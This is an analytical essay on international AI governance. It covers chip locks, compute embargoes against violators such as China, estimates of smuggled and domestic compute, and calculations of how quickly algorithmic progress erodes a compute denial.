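A coalition could try to combine denial and behavior change by cutting off a violator's chips and restoring them once it complies. This works best if inspectors can make the restored supply harmless. AI chips suit this approach better than an army's fuel or ammunition, because most uses of chips are legitimate. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries could keep running existing AI models on their chips as long as they accepted supervision. A violator would therefore stand to lose something valuable, which the coalition could safely restore if it complied.

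The members could build this into the hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could fit new chips with locks, so that the chips would keep working only with regular approval from several countries. Enforcement could then go as follows:

1. Inspectors or intelligence agencies find evidence of a forbidden training run.
2. The other members stop renewing their approval, and the violator's chips stop working.
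3. The violator lets inspectors confirm that it has ended the run and dealt with whatever it produced.
4. The members renew their approval in stages, starting with the facilities that are easiest to supervise.

This would avoid the main weakness of an embargo because it would reach chips the violator already had. It would also be much less dangerous than bombing a data center, and the members could undo it quickly if they turned out to be wrong.

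But the locks would have to resist a government with physical possession of the chips and years to work on them, and older chips would not have them. Current remote monitoring is not secure enough either. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would initially need continuous access to the chips. Simpler methods might help. With 2025 training methods, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one, so linking them with slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. It is harder to check whether someone is using an existing model for forbidden research.

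The third step is also difficult because a country can shut down a data center and keep a copy of the model it trained there, which may fit on a few hard drives. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium caused a similar problem, though uranium can't be copied. If the model itself is dangerous, ending the training run does not undo the violation, and the coalition might reasonably refuse to switch the chips back on. A violator that expected this would have less reason to cooperate.

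Even if the technology worked, governments might not accept it. Finke warns that countries are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A lock would let a foreign rival switch off hospitals' software along with forbidden training runs, and the rival might be tempted to do so in a dispute about tariffs. Washington's use of the H20 in trade talks would give China good reason to worry about this, and American officials would presumably worry about China too.

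An agreement could reduce that risk by requiring several members to vote before anyone's chips are disabled, and by setting a deadline for restoring them after a successful inspection. The vote would make misuse harder, but it would also slow enforcement, and a violator with allies in the coalition might escape punishment altogether. The deadline is probably more valuable. Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018, after a change of American president, while inspectors were still reporting that it had complied. A government that remembers this will want the return of its chips to depend on the inspectors' findings.

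## How long a denial of compute would have to last

An embargo on AI chips can stop working even if no country leaves the coalition imposing it. The target keeps the chips it already has, and it may make, smuggle or rent others. Researchers around the world also find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. All of this limits how long a chip shortage can keep the target from building a forbidden system.

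### Chips the target has or can get

Most estimates of how compute reaches a target under export controls concern China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, measures compute in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
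| Legally imported chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, though both estimates are very uncertain.

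Even a perfect embargo would leave China with the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the first three rows. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. China's chips are spread over many owners and sites, and most are already in use, but a determined government could presumably gather 100,000 of them.

China also makes more chips every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026.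 With only Chinese memory, Huawei might make the equivalent of around a million H100s in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory makers, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

Estimates of smuggling are less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is higher than ChinaTalk's figure, mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000, so more than half of the median comes from assumptions about what investigators missed. Epoch thinks the amount smuggled per year tripled from 2024 to 2025. Trade records also suggest a large illicit flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and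 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Rented chips are the largest source in the table and the easiest for a coalition to cut off, because companies outside China still own them. Renting them was generally legal until the American remote-access rule of November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. If a coalition honored those contracts, they could last longer than its embargo would be useful.

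Whether these amounts are large depends on the coalition's aim. Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's, but 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill nearly nine data centers of 100,000 H100s each. Scher and colleagues point out that, for a ban on dangerous systems, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total.

### Algorithms that need less compute

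Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examined 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls to about a third each year, so the yearly factor, *g*, is about 3.

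Newer estimates are mostly higher. In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He includes the training that follows a model's initial training, such as teaching it to reason through problems. He says the guess might change "depending on the day".

One common method is to choose a level of ability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. There are usually only a few such models, so the results can be absurd. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly improvement to a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The paper's main method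 gives a much more plausible factor of 6 a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its headline figure by weighting different levels of ability by judgment. According to Ho, the median of its estimates is 16×. MIRI wants to halt AI development, which gives it some reason to find a high number persuasive, but its own draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, uses 3×.

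For a target that is short of chips, *g* may be lower. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute, so a developer with few chips gains less from it.

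This helps a coalition, but probably not against the targets that matter most. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, while 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed can perform 10²² in under three weeks. Ho calculates that the paper's results imply a factor of about 2.2 a year at 10²³ operations. The results also leave out most gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for much of the recent progress.

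Denying a target chips may do little to stop it from discovering new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s. A method that takes little compute to invent may still be useful mainly in large training runs. Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, though, and the compute that new innovations require has been growing by about 2.5 times a year, so a shortage may hamper research more in the future.

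All these estimates concern training. The price of running a finished model is also falling, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove those two effects, but the resulting estimate measures progress in running models, so it cannot replace *g*.

### From yearly rates to a period of denial

A simple calculation combines these rates. It is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose a forbidden system needs *R* times as much compute as the target has today. The requirement falls by a factor of *g* a year, and the target's own compute grows by a factor of *s*. After *t* years, the system needs *R*/*gᵗ* times the target's original compute, and the target has *sᵗ* times that amount. Denial ends when the two are equal, which happens after

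*t* = ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *s*) years.

If *R* is 100, *g* is 3 and the target gains no compute (*s* = 1), the gap shrinks from 100 to 33 after one year, 11 after two and 3.7 after three, and closes after 4.2 years. If the target's compute also grows by half each year (*s* = 1.5), the gap closes after 3.1 years. If *R* is 1,000 and the target gains no compute, it closes after 6.3 years, so making the gap ten times larger adds only about two years.

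The table repeats the calculation with newer estimates of *g*. The value *s* = 1.5 is roughly right for China in 2026, because Huawei's expected output would increase the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country by about half.

| Yearly fall in compute needed, *g* | *R* = 100, *s* = 1 | *R* = 100, *s* = 1.5 | *R* = 1,000, *s* = 1 | *R* = 1,000, *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 10.0 years | 6.3 years |
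| 3 (2024 estimate) | 4.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 6 (*Rosetta Stone*) | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 (high end of Ho's range) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

With Ho's best guess, the formula implies that a hundredfold shortage of compute lasts at most two years. It assumes that the target learns of every improvement as soon as anyone makes it, so secrecy at the leading companies could make the shortage last somewhat longer.

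*R* depends heavily on the target. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a group could keep 16 H100s without supervision. If a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 similar chips, the group's *R* starts at about 600 to 6,000. The group could train such a model after six to eight years if *g* is 3, or after three to four years if *g* is 10. It could do so sooner if it could train one model across several small clusters in different places.

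China starts much closer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. For a system that needed all of Colossus 2, *R* would be about 14. With *s* = 1.5, China would close that gap in 1.8 years if *g* is 3, or in one year if *g* is 10. Combining several sites would close it sooner.

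Reducing the target's supply of compute helps less than one might expect. Taking away half of its chips doubles *R*, which adds between seven and eight months to the delay if *g* is 3 and less than four months if *g* is 10. Cutting off all the compute that China rents abroad would add about five months at *g* = 3 or a little over two at *g* = 10. Selling the target better chips shortens the delay. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent would still have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20. A target that relied on H20s and could replace them one for one with such chips would gain as much as it would from more than two years of algorithmic progress at *g* = 3.

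A patient target can also run its chips for longer. If it spends a year on a training run instead of three months, it needs only a quarter as many chips and can start earlier. If *g* is 3, it finishes about half a year sooner. If *g* is 10, it finishes slightly later than if it had waited for better algorithms, so rapid progress can give the target a reason to wait even though it also shortens the denial.

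### Why a fixed limit decays

Once the target can build the forbidden system with the compute it has, keeping the coalition together gains nothing unless the members tighten the limit. If *R* is 100 and *g* is 10, the target reaches that point in two years. At the 10 percent yearly collapse rate used in the earlier model, a coalition has an 82 percent chance of surviving that long, so in this case the limit will probably become useless before the coalition falls apart.

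*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international body to develop advanced AI, already said that the body should lower its compute limit over time. But each reduction further restricts members that are still following the rules, and they have to agree again, possibly under new leaders and with more money invested in AI than when they signed.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses the problem but makes tightening a limit harder than it needs to be. The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto that approval. So if the two countries disagreed, the old limit would return, even if developers could by then train a forbidden system within it.

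The agreement could reverse the default, as the snapback mechanism did for sanctions on Iran, by including a yearly reduction that takes effect unless the members agree to suspend it. Neither country could then weaken the limit by refusing to act. The members would still have to guess *g* in advance. If they cut the limit to a third of its level each year while the compute needed fell to a tenth, the limit would still become less effective, though more slowly than a fixed limit would. If they overestimated *g*, they would forbid harmless work.

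A limit on chips also can't keep falling indefinitely. A limit of 16 H100s would reach a single chip in two and a half years if it were divided by three every year, and in about 14 months if it were divided by ten. After that, inspectors would have to look for individual chips and eventually for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

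The remaining option is to slow the research itself. If *g* and *s* are both 1, the gap never closes and denial can last as long as the coalition does. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans research mainly for this reason, though they acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so a government might struggle to hire many of them secretly. But the draft lets anyone keep twice Barnett's eight H100s without supervision, so the members could not enforce the ban by counting chips and would depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

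Automation would make such a ban much harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI systems may take over much of the work behind algorithmic progress relatively early, which could speed up that progress. Interviews with researchers would then reveal less about the work. Ho is less sure that automation would speed up progress enormously, because some methods bring large gains only to developers who also use more compute.

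Even without automation, progress is uneven from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at *g* = 3. An annual review could miss an advance like that until someone had already used it.

### Delay, a lead and permanent prevention

A coalition that wants a delay can calculate the starting gap it needs by rearranging the formula to *R* = (*g* × *s*)ᵗ. Suppose it again needs three years to build a defense, and the target's compute does not grow. It must then start with a 27-fold gap if *g* is 3 and a thousandfold gap if *g* is 10. Delay is the least demanding goal because the coalition only has to hold together for those three years.

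The formula gives the time until the target succeeds, which is longer than the delay caused by the embargo, because a target that could buy chips freely would also need time to acquire enough of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the target's compute would have grown at that rate without an embargo and does not grow under one, then when *g* is 3, a hundredfold gap closes in 2.3 years without the embargo and 4.2 years with it, so the embargo gains 1.9 years. When *g* is 10, it gains only seven months, because better algorithms close most of the gap in either case. For a rich target that could have bought everything at once, the embargo gains nearly all the time the formula gives.

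A lead over the target lasts longer, because better algorithms help both sides. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that a given level of ability takes less compute to reach over time, while the compute needed for the best systems keeps rising as long as larger training runs produce better systems. An embargo can therefore preserve a lead well after the target has caught up with the systems that existed when the embargo began.

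The same kind of arithmetic gives the size of the lead. Suppose the leader has *L* times as much compute as the target, the leader's compute grows by a factor of *a* a year, and both use the same algorithms. The target is then ln *L* / (ln *g* + ln *a*) years behind. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so *L* is about 7. With *a* = 2.5 and *g* = 10, China would be about seven months behind, which matches Finke's estimate of the American lead. The match may be partly luck, since China would be nearly a year behind with *g* = 3.

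If American compute kept growing 2.5 times a year and Chinese compute only 1.5 times, the seven months would become 13 after three years. This kind of denial has no expiry date, but the leader has to keep adding compute, as American companies are doing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

An agreement to stop building more powerful systems removes that advantage. Once the leaders stop, everyone else has a fixed level to reach, and the ordinary formula applies again. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain others, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

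Permanent prevention by denying chips alone looks close to impossible at current rates of algorithmic progress. Even ten years of prevention, with no growth in the target's compute, would require a starting gap of about 59,000-fold if *g* is 3. For a system that takes 100,000 H100s, that means limiting every possible offender to one or two H100s. If *g* is 10, the gap would have to be ten-billion-fold. Nobody knows the limits of algorithmic progress, so it may slow long before then, but a coalition cannot count on that.

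Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They also mention the harsher option of dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries time to intervene. They don't propose this, because it would also end the peaceful use of existing AI.

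### If capability has no sharp threshold

The formula assumes that a target either can or cannot build the forbidden system. In practice, abilities may emerge gradually, and developers can get more out of an existing model by letting it work longer on each problem. So a coalition may be unable to name an amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

Denial would therefore weaken over a period instead of ending on a single date. Suppose the danger begins to matter at *R* = 10 and is fully present at *R* = 1,000. If *g* is 3 and the target gains no compute, denial weakens between about two and six years after it starts. If *g* is 10, it weakens between one and three years after it starts. A gradual increase in danger might give the coalition some warning, but it also gives the members more to argue about, because there is no point at which the limit clearly fails.

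Uncertainty about *g* matters more than uncertainty about *R*. Because the formula uses logarithms, a tenfold error in *R* changes the answer by only about two years at *g* = 3 and one year at *g* = 10. But the period for a hundredfold gap falls from 6.6 years at the low end of Ho's range for *g* to 1.2 years at the high end.

### Whether denial builds the target's chip industry

Cutting a country off from foreign chips gives its own manufacturers a captive market. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) that domestic products will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market that year. The shortage also pushes Chinese AI companies to work closely with Huawei, which could help Huawei fix its software, one of its weakest points.

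The 90 percent figure overstates the effect. A domestic company's share of a market can rise simply because its foreign competitors have left. The Chinese government has also chosen to favor local suppliers. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip when American controls allowed their sale. China would probably keep trying to become self-sufficient even if the controls ended.

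These figures give no reason to expect that denial will backfire soon. If China could buy freely and its stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents grew 2.5-fold each year, it would have about 110 million after four years. Even the optimistic forecast has Huawei producing only 12 to 18 million in 2030. The controls also cover advanced chipmaking machines, so Chinese chipmakers cannot respond to the larger market as quickly as they would like.

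The objection is more serious the longer the denial has to last. A coalition can stop selling chips to a country that depends on imports, but it has little to withhold from one that makes its own chips and chipmaking machines. An embargo that gains a few years now might leave the coalition without this tool in the 2030s. That loss is acceptable if the coalition uses the delay well, but not if it hopes to keep the target short of chips permanently.

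### If one crossing is irreversible

In most sanctions cases, governments can still repair a late failure. If an arms embargo breaks down in its eighth year and a militia buys ammunition, governments can restore the embargo, and the militia will eventually use up what it bought. Restoring a denial of compute would not have the same effect on an AI model trained during the lapse, because running a model does not use it up.

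Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. Barnett rates four as reversible, including weak enforcement and a refusal to accept inspections, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the pattern is plausible because governments can rebuild a collapsed coalition, whereas they cannot make researchers everywhere forget a method.

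Even if an honest developer deleted a dangerous model, other countries could not be sure that every copy was gone. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, spread over different chips and saved at different stages, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Running the model would also take far fewer chips than training it. A model trained on 100,000 chips might run on a single cluster of only a few, so an embargo strict enough to prevent the training might not stop someone with a copy from using it.

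An embargo that fails late can be worse in one respect than one that fails early. Suppose an embargo holds for four years while algorithms improve threefold a year, and then the target regains access to chips. Each chip can now do work that took 81 chips when the embargo began. The target's AI may pass quickly through levels of ability that it would otherwise have reached one at a time, leaving other countries less time to react. This can happen only if research continues during the embargo, so anyone who wants a long halt has another reason to worry about research as well as chips.

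A temporary denial can still be useful, because defenses built in the meantime may keep working after it fails. A forbidden training run would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, since any safe limit has to forbid some harmless systems. But if a single run over the limit could be catastrophic, the chance of preventing any such run for the whole period matters much more to the coalition than the average number of years gained.

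Barnett expects no reliable warning before a point of no return, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. He therefore recommends tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, before governments have decided whether to restrict AI. These early measures would be fairly cheap, but they would cost more if governments also set limits low enough to allow for all their uncertainty.

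Scher and colleagues compare their proposal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most observers credit with limiting the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. The treaty can count as a success despite these four exceptions because other countries have so far been able to deter the states that have the bomb. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could deter a superintelligence, so they think their proposal could not allow even one exception.
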